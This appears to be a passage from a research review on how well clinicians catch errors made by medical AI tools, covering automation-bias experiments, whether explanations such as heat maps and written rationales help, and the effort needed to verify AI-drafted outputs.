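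Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The right answer was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates. They gave it 69.5 for the patients the AI had labeled "highly sensitive" and 51 for those it had labeled "barely sensitive". They may have been more accurate about the second group because they could compare treated patients with untreated ones. About 13 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients went without the drug, but only about three of the "highly sensitive" ones did. Following the label kept the physicians from seeing most of the evidence against it.

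In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "barely sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the right answer was zero. Too few untreated patients can't explain this result. About 19 of the 30 patients in the "barely sensitive" group went untreated and most of them recovered anyway, which should have been a strong hint that the drug didn't work. In both experiments the rating for the "highly sensitive" group was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered and forgot to subtract the recoveries that would have happened without the drug.

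It isn't clear how much of this has to do with AI. The same researchers found the same pattern in members of the public in 2025, when the labels weren't described as AI-based. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their ratings of this AI's reliability didn't predict how they used the drug. The task was also very simplified, with an invented disease and no history or examination to check the label against. Participants came from an online survey platform and were self-declared doctors. Vinas and colleagues think participants probably assumed someone had already validated the system, and that doctors might have resisted the label more if it had been marked as experimental.

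Spotting this kind of error is closer to a hospital's job of monitoring a tool than to a bedside check. Still, the physicians had better evidence for spotting it than they would ever get on a ward, because they saw 60 outcomes in a single sitting, each immediate and unambiguous.

### Wrong readings of images

Two older experiments found that wrong advice sways specialists as well as generalists. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of those cases right and 28% got both wrong, so they were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong, so they were right in about 38%. Human experts had written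 all of the advice, but some participants thought it came from an AI and others thought it came from an experienced radiologist. This belief made no significant difference to their accuracy, although the radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting mammograms, about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did so 82% and 46% of the time.

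Some of the wrong diagnoses would have occurred without the advice, but neither experiment included unaided readers to show how many. In an eye-tracking study described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers under both conditions. It suggests that a missing mark can mislead a reader about as badly as a misplaced one.

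### Why the results differ

The table lists results from cases where clinicians were shown an identifiable wrong output. The measures aren't equivalent, because some count the errors clinicians caught and others count the correct answers they gave despite wrong advice.

| Experiment | Wrong output | What clinicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme drug dose | Stopped 83% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Diagnostic advice with inserted errors | Scored about 62% (estimate) |
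| Gaube and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis from a chest X-ray | Right in about 50% of cases (radiologists) or 38% (other physicians) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong category for a mammogram | Right in 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (very experienced) |
| Biro and colleagues | Error in a drafted reply to a patient | Dealt with about 25% to 35% |
| September 2026 study of junior clinicians | Fabricated statement | Found 15.8% |

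The order roughly follows how conspicuous the error was. A massive dose of vasopressor looks wrong from the number alone, but a mammogram in the wrong category looks like an ordinary reading, and a fabricated sentence reads as confidently as the true ones around it. Comparing different experiments is weak evidence for this, but Gaube and colleagues found a similar pattern within theirs. Wrong advice did the most damage where physicians were least likely to see the contrary evidence unaided. They did well on one X-ray whether the advice was right or wrong. They did much worse with wrong advice on two others, where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where readers are known to miss things.

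*For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, says that people checking the notes may find omissions particularly hard to identify because they have to recognise what is absent. It also reports one of the more encouraging figures on human checking, which cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition mistakes are often obvious, and a doctor who was in the room also remembers what the patient said.

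That memory gives the doctor a standard to check against. The Imperial physicians had one too, because intensivists know roughly how much vasopressor a patient with sepsis receives. A diagnosis has no such normal range, so a physician usually needs a better candidate to reject one, and finding it takes most of the work of making the diagnosis. The physicians in the drug-labelling experiments had even less to check against, because nobody has prior knowledge of an invented disease.

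The Imperial physicians had also chosen their own dose before they saw the AI's, whereas Gaube's participants received the advice along with the X-ray. The order seems to matter, since researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view. But a prior judgement helps most when it is easy to compare with the AI's advice, as when both are numbers. A physician who has settled on pneumonia and then reads a fluent case for pulmonary embolism still has to decide which is right.

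Another difference is that the Imperial physicians were asked after every dose whether they would stop it, while Biro's physicians were not asked a similar question about each draft. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* gives some idea of how much difference a direct question can make. Its 48 participants made diagnoses with an AI that became less reliable over four blocks of cases. Afterwards, 12.5% mentioned the decline unprompted. When the researchers asked whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed the decline, though some of them may have been agreeing with a leading question. Most participants did not report it even when asked.

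Senior clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice in some studies but not in others. Very experienced mammogram readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, more advanced training strongly protected against automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the sample was only 20 residents. But senior and junior physicians at Imperial let through similar shares of unsafe doses, and none of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Participants in the two drug-labelling experiments averaged 13 and 11 years of practice and made the same mistake as the public. Most likely, knowledge of the particular task protects people, and years of practice help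 only to the extent that they bring that knowledge.

Senior doctors may also reject more advice without being better at picking out the wrong advice. In the study of ear images, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors rejected the AI's diagnosis in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. When they did so, professors were right about as often as senior residents (11 of 26 cases and 14 of 30), while junior residents were right in only 8 of 48. Junior residents seem to be worse at telling wrong advice from right, while professors and senior residents seem to differ mainly in how readily they reject advice.

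In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote or chose the errors, and so decided how hard they would be to catch. A physician who misses a plausible mistake attributed to GPT-4o, now an old model, would probably also miss it if it were attributed to a newer one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in three of six cases. The age of the model matters less than whether the inserted errors resemble those that current systems make. If newer models make fewer crude mistakes, the ones that remain may be harder to spot than anything in these trials.

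An AI's own errors, unlike inserted ones, also tend to fall on cases that are hard for everyone. In the simulated primary care consultations, where no errors were inserted, physicians often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI without seeing its suggestion. A researcher who plants errors in easy cases will see more doctors misled by advice when they would otherwise have been right. This is a fair test of automation bias, but it may exaggerate how many of a real tool's errors a doctor working alone would have avoided.

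### When the tool is nearly always right

Errors appeared in half of the cases with doctored advice in the Pakistani trial, a third of the Imperial doses, 30% of the later mammograms in the Dratsch experiment, a quarter of Gaube's X-rays and 22% of Biro's drafts. *Augmentation or erosion?* says that the rate in the mammogram experiment far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as the laboratory searches and breast-screening practice described earlier showed. Research on automation gives reason to expect that people will also miss a larger share of AI errors when those errors are rare.

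*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* gives two separate reasons why people miss failures. Operators get worse at picking out infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they work on a task, whatever they think of the machine. They also come to overtrust systems that almost never fail, such as those that fail once in ten million hours of use.

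No clinical AI comes near that figure. If a tool is wrong once in 50 or 100 uses, its errors should be frequent enough to keep users careful, but only if users notice them. A missed error looks to the user just like a correct output. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and a clinician catches 30% of its errors, the clinician sees it fail only 1.5% of the time, so it seems more than three times as reliable as it is. Missing errors can therefore lead clinicians to trust the tool more and so miss more errors.

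Later outcomes correct the impression less than one might hope. The physicians in the drug-labelling experiments saw the result of every decision within seconds and still believed the labels. In the study with the deteriorating AI, average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 over the four blocks. Participants who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer had the best chance to notice the change, since they could compare the two every time. When asked, a third of them said they had noticed it, compared with 42% of those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference of two people.

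Catching an error may not keep people alert for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who delegate programming to AI agents, found that a visible failure gave users a clear reason to question the agent, but the effect appeared short-lived. Users also checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. Programmers aren't clinicians, but a doctor with a long AI-drafted summary to check and a full waiting room faces much the same constraints.

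All this suggests that the experiments overstate how well clinicians would catch errors from a good tool. Participants who see an error in every second or fourth case have recent proof that the advice can be wrong, and many will have guessed that the researchers are testing them. A tool with rarer errors can still be safer, even if clinicians miss a larger share of them. Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians miss 40% of errors when half of the outputs are wrong and 70% when one in a hundred is. In 1,000 outputs, they would miss 200 errors from the bad tool and seven from the good one. Applying the 40% from an experiment with frequent errors to the good tool would underestimate the number missed, predicting four instead of seven.

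But other features of the experiments make participants less likely to catch errors than clinicians would be at work. With a written case, participants can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, the two things that saved the woman with the dialysis catheter. No patient is harmed if an online participant clicks through too fast. Participants also have no time to learn a tool's weak spots. A radiologist might learn them after a year with the same software, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Researchers also usually try to make their errors plausible, while real tools sometimes make obvious ones, such as giving a hospital's address as "456 Care Road".

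Most of the experiments also measure only whether the first clinician catches an error. In practice, several other people can have a chance to catch it before it does harm. The first check missed the false diabetes diagnosis in the London man's record, but a nurse taking blood caught it. An experiment that tested only the person who approved the summary would have counted the error as missed.

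## Whether explanations help clinicians spot errors

Clinicians caught conspicuous errors far more often than plausible ones, and many researchers have proposed that explanations might make the plausible ones easier to notice. An explanation here is anything a tool shows alongside an output to tell the user why it produced that output. Nagendran and colleagues, who tracked the eye movements of the Imperial College physicians, describe the hope that a doctor who can see the reasons for a suggestion can "debug" it before acting on it.

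### Five kinds of explanation

Feature importance ranks the facts about a patient by how much each contributed to the output. In the Imperial simulation, the screen listed the five facts that contributed most to each recommended dose. A heat map colours the regions of an image that contributed most. If a tool labels a mole as melanoma, its heat map might colour one ragged edge.

Other explanations use similar cases. A dermatology tool can show photographs that resemble the patient's skin and are labelled with the diagnosis it predicted. The Imperial screen described the three past cases that had supposedly influenced the recommendation most.

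A tool can also predict the outcomes of alternatives. The Imperial screen showed an estimate of how changing the dose would alter the patient's short-term risk of death, and a sentence comparing the recommended dose with the other options. The researchers invented both the doses and these explanations, but modelled the explanations on kinds that real dosing systems can produce.

Finally, a language model can write a rationale in ordinary prose, such as "The lesion is suspicious because of its irregular border". Some tools also display a confidence level, which indicates how likely the tool's output is to be correct but doesn't explain the output.

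### The argument for explanation as a safeguard

An explanation can work as a safeguard against errors if four things are true:

- it reflects what actually produced the output;
- when the output is wrong, the explanation is visibly faulty;
- clinicians look at the explanation and are able to judge it;
- their judgement leads them to reject wrong outputs more than right ones.

An explanation that makes clinicians more willing to accept all of a tool's advice shifts their threshold for accepting it (the criterion) without changing their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice (d′). Such an explanation fails as a safeguard, even if clinicians' average accuracy rises because the tool is usually right.

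### What the explanation reflects

Heat maps give only a rough idea of what a model did. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, they are often noisy and can change substantially after a slight change to the image. Maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method, are easier to read but may colour a broad region instead of the precise structure that matters.

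A written rationale can have even less to do with the output. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used one model to predict skin diseases and another, GPT-4V, to write reasons for predictions it had played no part in making. Using one model for both jobs doesn't solve the problem. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which models' explanations did not accurately reflect how they reached their decisions.

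Developers can try to build the reasons for a diagnosis into the model. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a classifier trained to recognise the visual signs dermatologists use to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The classifier names the signs it finds and marks where they are.

A doctor at the bedside may not need an explanation that faithfully describes how the model reached its answer. If an explanation mentions an irregular border, a dermatologist can check the mole's border, whichever program wrote the explanation. Faithfulness matters more to a hospital monitoring a tool over many patients. The hospital may want to know, for instance, whether the model has learned to rely on a ruler that happens to appear in photographs of suspicious moles.

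### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

In the dermatology study, the reasons given for wrong answers usually weren't obviously bad, so explanations would not reliably expose errors. GPT-4V's explanations for wrong predictions rarely included invented clinical signs, but they often cited ambiguous criteria that the lesion only partly met. In one case, GPT-4V predicted melanoma when the patient had an atypical but benign mole. The rationale included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Atypical moles are often asymmetrical, so a reader could check this statement, find it true and still end up with the wrong diagnosis.

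Other kinds of explanation have a similar weakness. The study's similar-case display retrieved only images with the predicted diagnosis, so a wrong prediction came with real examples of the wrong disease. Likewise, if a dosing model overestimates a drug's benefit, it will probably also predict too few deaths at the high dose it recommends.

When an AI gives a wrong answer, its explanation is sometimes wrong too. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 reason step by step through 20 radiology cases. It got four diagnoses wrong, and the researchers classed its explanation as incorrect in all four, so a radiologist who checked every step could have found a mistake. But GPT-4 also gave incorrect explanations for some correct diagnoses, so a radiologist who rejected every diagnosis with a flawed explanation would have rejected some correct ones.

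### Where the physicians looked

Nagendran and colleagues studied whether physicians look at the explanations when the AI's advice seems dangerous. They analysed the eye movements of 19 physicians, who averaged 3.6 years in the specialty, in the Imperial simulation. The AI's recommendation appeared on a large screen with all four explanations, which changed corners between patients so that none benefited from its position.

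The researchers counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The explanations drew an average of 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that was not significant. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. Fixations on the explanations rose by about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, but Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few physicians to detect a difference of this kind. Their confidence intervals are compatible with anything from no increase to an increase of about 50%.

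The explanations for each patient were also the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, because varying them would have required a larger experiment. A physician who studied them closely could at best have noticed that they didn't fit the dose. The experiment therefore tested whether dangerous advice makes physicians look at the explanations, but it couldn't test whether they would recognise a bad explanation.

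The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their rating of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it. They gave the similar training cases only 1.4, yet looked at them more than at any other explanation relative to the space they took up. These cases contained a lot of text, so they may have taken longer to read. Physicians also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's displays as when looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin, and more frequent blinking usually indicates less concentration.

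Festor and colleagues reported nearly identical fixation counts for the AI screen, but both sets of figures almost certainly come from the same physicians, so they should not be counted as two findings. Each paper analysed 19 physicians, 13 of them men, under the same ethics approval, and Festor and colleagues call the other paper a "sister manuscript".

Chanda and colleagues found that when the AI explained its diagnosis, dermatologists averaged 22.7 eye fixations on cases where they disagreed with it and 16.7 where they agreed. The gap was nearly as large without explanations (19.6 and 14.2). Disagreement seems to have made them look harder, with or without an explanation.

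### Readers who could not judge the explanation

An explanation is of little use to someone who can't judge it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* with 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third had no explanations, a third had correct AI-generated ones, and a third had misleading ones, which often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

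*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that students answered 21% of questions correctly with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence about equally, from 1.4 to 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students with misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could not have relied on their own doubts to know when to ask for help.

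These students knew very little about the questions. If each question had five options, guessing would have produced a score of 20%. They didn't know enough to notice that an explanation was wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how a qualified doctor would have done.

The failure of the correct explanations is harder to understand. When students given misleading explanations answered wrongly, they chose the option the explanation promoted 70% of the time, or in about 64% of all their answers. Students given correct explanations chose the right option only 23% of the time. If students couldn't tell good explanations from bad ones, they should have followed both about equally often. In the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) connect the result with evidence that ready-made answers leave learners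 with shallower knowledge. But students don't need deep knowledge to pick an option that an explanation recommends. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed to their preferred option more clearly. The trial is good evidence that a plausible explanation can steer novices towards a particular error, but weaker evidence that correct explanations are useless.

### More willing to follow, right or wrong

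Clinicians may not act on a faulty explanation even when the fault is visible. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions they were shown came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, and those for the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that had no bearing on the disease. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

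The clinicians may have overlooked the misplaced colours, or seen them and not known what they meant. People may also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment outside medicine in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

The dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, shows the effect most clearly. In the December 2025 preprint, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with one kind of explanation. The table shows the percentage-point change in their accuracy after the AI's help.

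| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Compared with the bare prediction, the written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was correct and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when the AI was incorrect. With those effects, the rationale improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so the rationale produced the best average accuracy even though participants who saw it were the worst at resisting the AI's errors.

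Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which the physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so that "a bad explanation gets caught".

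The physicians' scores don't establish whether they followed the AI's bad advice, because only 11.5% of their unaided first choices were correct. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another has followed bad advice, but their score stays the same. The physicians were willing to take suggestions, since their accuracy roughly tripled with the AI's help. Xu and colleagues also compared them with 320 medical students on the same task, and found that more of the students were right only when the AI was right. The students may have deferred more, or they may have known too little to succeed without the AI.

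The written rationale may not have helped the physicians diagnose. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with the rationale and by 25.8 points with the prediction alone. Zewe reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, although in the preprint this difference could easily be due to chance. The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with the rationale than when they worked unaided, which could be useful if physicians who feel unsure go on to ask a colleague.

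*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies from medicine and other fields. It concluded that explanations often make users more willing to accept a system but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The studies covered tasks too different to give a single figure for the effect of explanations, but the review's conclusion fits the dermatology results well.

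### Trials in which explanations helped

Two recent experiments with specialists found that explanations helped. Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 US radiologists, each of whom diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. Radiologists with the step-by-step rationale scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

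Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the step-by-step rationale helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures suggest otherwise. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the rationale and 30.6% of the time with only the diagnosis and a minimal explanation. The rationale looks helpful only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses, where radiologists followed the top suggestion 63% to 80% of the time when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may discourage readers from thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it.

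The benefit over the bare diagnosis seems to have come mainly from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't. Radiologists with the rationale also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often. They caught the same share of wrong ones, so this is a real benefit and raises d′. But they accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the explanation was flawed and 91% when it was sound, so the quality of the reasoning apparently made little difference to them.

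The advantage over the bare diagnosis was also no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience. It did not appear among the cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, although limiting the analysis to these cases excluded some in which the format could have mattered.

Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified photographs of skin lesions, half of them melanomas. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later with explanations too. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the explanations always came second, some of the improvement may have come from seeing the images twice. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly,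 but the research they cite concerns radiology.

An earlier study from the same group, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and trust, but according to the later paper, accuracy did not rise significantly. The earlier system showed every sign it had predicted, including doubtful ones, while the later system showed only the sign predicted with the most confidence. Chanda and colleagues think the longer list may have confused people, and that explanations given with the most confidence are also more likely to be correct.

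In both successful experiments, the participants were specialists who had the image in front of them, and the explanations described features of the image in terms that specialists use themselves. The AI was usually right, and the researchers measured success mainly by overall accuracy. Neither experiment showed that specialists rejected more wrong answers with explanations than with the diagnosis alone.

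### Explanations that let clinicians check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. This would account for much of the evidence. A member of the public can see that a mole has an uneven border but can't tell whether it is uneven enough to suggest cancer. The students could read an argument about a diagnosis but lacked the knowledge to check its steps. Specialists are better able to compare a described feature with the image, although the radiologists' results suggest that they don't always do so.

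*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the proposal in medicine. In the study, 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. The AI's advice was wrong for six of the X-rays. Half of the participants could open a card with instructions on where to look and what to look for, such as a blunted angle where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. The card had no heat map and did not repeat or add to the AI's conclusion.

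When the AI was wrong, participants who could open the card looked back and forth between the AI's advice and the X-ray more often than those without the card (8.5 times per image compared with 6.0). They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3), but the share of their time spent on it did not change, so they took longer over the whole decision. They accepted wrong advice without any recorded check, such as zooming in, in 31% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those without the card. Part of that difference may be because opening the card counted as a check.

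The extra looking made little difference to the answers. Participants with the card rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it. That is about nine more rejections out of 168, and Han and colleagues don't claim it as an improvement. Telling people where the evidence is may get them to look at it, but they still have to interpret it.

A heat map usually fails Fok and Weld's test for the same reason. Suppose a tool diagnoses pneumonia and colours a patch at the base of the right lung. The doctor learns where to look, but the patch could equally be fluid, a collapsed part of the lung or a tumour, any of which might produce the same heat map. The doctor has to read the X-ray to find out, which is the task the tool was supposed to help with.

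The map is more useful when the question is whether something is there at all. If a tool reports a small nodule and marks its location, a radiologist can look there and may see that the "nodule" is a blood vessel viewed end-on. A map can also reveal a problem when it colours something irrelevant, such as a label on the film. But a sensible-looking map doesn't make the diagnosis right, and the biased models in the Jabbour experiment reduced clinicians' accuracy nearly as much with a visibly wrong map as with no map.

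An explanation that quotes a laboratory value can help clinicians spot errors because they can check the value themselves. For example, a tool might advise stopping a patient's potassium tablets because the patient's potassium was dangerously high at six that morning, at 6.1 millimoles per litre. The doctor can open the laboratory record and check the patient's name, the time and the number. If the tool has invented the value or taken it from another patient, it won't match the record. This check works because the laboratory record doesn't depend on the tool. Finding the same number in the tool's own summary would not be enough. The check also has to be quick, or a busy doctor may skip it.

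Advice can be wrong even when it quotes a genuine value. Red blood cells can burst in the sample tube and release potassium, so a patient with a high potassium reading may have a normal level. The tool may also have overlooked a later result. A doctor who confirms the quoted number still has to decide whether the advice follows from it. The asymmetrical mole was a similar case, in which a true remark supported a false diagnosis. But a doctor who knows about burst cells can order a repeat test, while someone looking at a photograph of a mole may have no quick way to check the diagnosis.

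Quotations could have exposed some of the errors in the summary that Annie wrote for the London man with tonsillitis. If the software had been required to link each diagnosis to a line in the hospital's letter, a reader who followed the link for type 2 diabetes would have found nothing to support it. But the summary also left out the tonsillitis, and the reader would have had to open the original letter to notice that, because a missing diagnosis has no link.

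## The burden of verifying an output

Verification burden is the time and mental effort needed to find out whether an output is right. A reader could have opened one hospital letter and seen that Annie's summary left out the tonsillitis. If a patient has spent three weeks in hospital, checking the notes for what a summary leaves out may take an hour.

The burden of verifying an output differs from workload, which is everything a clinician has to get through in a shift. A doctor on a quiet shift may have one output that is very laborious to check, while a doctor on a busy shift may have 50 that each need only a glance. Workload affects checking mainly by limiting the time left for it.

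Verification burden also differs from case difficulty, which is how likely a competent reader is to get a case wrong. Many doctors would miss early Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands, because it can cause little more than tiredness and weight loss. But once a tool has suggested it, a hormone test can usually confirm it or rule it out. A list of a patient's past operations is easy to read, but checking that it is complete may mean going through 20 years of letters.

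### Verification complexity

Most human-factors researchers long thought that automation bias occurred only when people had several tasks at once, like pilots who fly an aircraft while monitoring its systems. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found the bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and had high verification complexity, meaning it was complicated to confirm whether the automation was right. Lyell and Coiera concluded that the bias is associated with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, whether a person has one task or several. If so, giving doctors a quiet room and one task at a time won't remove the bias.

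The evidence for this was limited. Lyell and Coiera described the literature as fragmented, and few of the studies reported whether people with automation did significantly worse than people without it.

A team that included both reviewers tested the idea more directly in the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students. Short scenarios listed three drugs and three other facts about the patient, such as allergies or test results, while long ones listed eight drugs and nine other facts, any of which might make a drug dangerous. Lyell and colleagues counted 320 prescribing errors of all kinds when the software gave no alerts, 132 when its alerts were correct and 597 when they were faulty. But the bias was no worse in the long scenarios. Faulty alerts raised the share of students who missed the dangerous drug by 27 percentage points in the long scenarios and 33 points in the short ones.

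This counts against the theory but may not refute it. A longer list meant more checks, but each check was as easy as before. A student who doubted a false alert needed to read one page of the drug reference, however many other drugs were on the list. The researchers later suggested another possible reason, that even the short scenarios were demanding enough to bring out the bias.

### What the students looked up

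In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used the prescribing software's log of every visit to the drug reference to see what each student had checked. They excluded scenarios with interruptions. Students opened the reference at least once in 65% of the remaining scenarios, and 11 of the 120 students never opened it.

When students did use the reference, they spent 34% of their time on it without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. Every student worked under all three conditions in random order, so the alerts almost certainly caused the drop. Some of the drop was reasonable, since a good alert is supposed to save people from looking everything up.

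The alerts also changed where students looked. Students opened the dangerous drug's page about as often with a correct alert as they did without alerts, but fewer opened it when the software failed to flag the drug. A tool's verification burden can therefore depend on whether it gives a warning. An alert shows the user which page to read, but checking the absence of an alert means looking up every drug on the list.

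Students who skipped the relevant page generally made more errors. Those who obeyed a false alert spent 24% of their time on the reference, compared with 30% for those who made no error. Students chose how much to read, so the careful or knowledgeable ones may have both read more and made fewer errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think the lack of checking very likely caused errors, which seems right for students who had no other way of knowing that a drug was unsafe.

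Even when students read the page that contradicted a false alert, 46% still followed the alert. The check was about as easy as designers could make it, since the alert linked to the page and a pharmacist had confirmed that the pages were clear and sufficient.

The students may have read too quickly. They spent about 20% of their time on the reference in the long scenarios, compared with 34% in the short ones. Based on typical scenario times, that is roughly a minute in each, even though the long scenarios had eight drugs and the short ones had three. Students seem to have been willing to spend only a fixed amount of time checking, so they gave each drug less time when there were more of them.

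A separate analysis of the same experiment complicates Lyell and Coiera's advice to reduce cognitive load. Students who missed the dangerous drug had experienced less cognitive load than those who caught it, so they were more likely saving themselves effort than overwhelmed. A tool that makes the whole task feel easier might encourage this, but one that makes only the checking easier would discourage it.

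### Errors in drafted discharge documents

A prescribing alert contains one claim, which a clinician can check against one page of a drug reference. A document drafted by a language model may contain dozens of claims from different parts of the record, so some of its errors are much harder to check than others.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a trial posted in October 2026, found a wide gap between two kinds of error in the same discharge documents. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two groups. For one group, staff assembled the documents from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers drafted them for clinicians to review. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

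Clinicians removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%).

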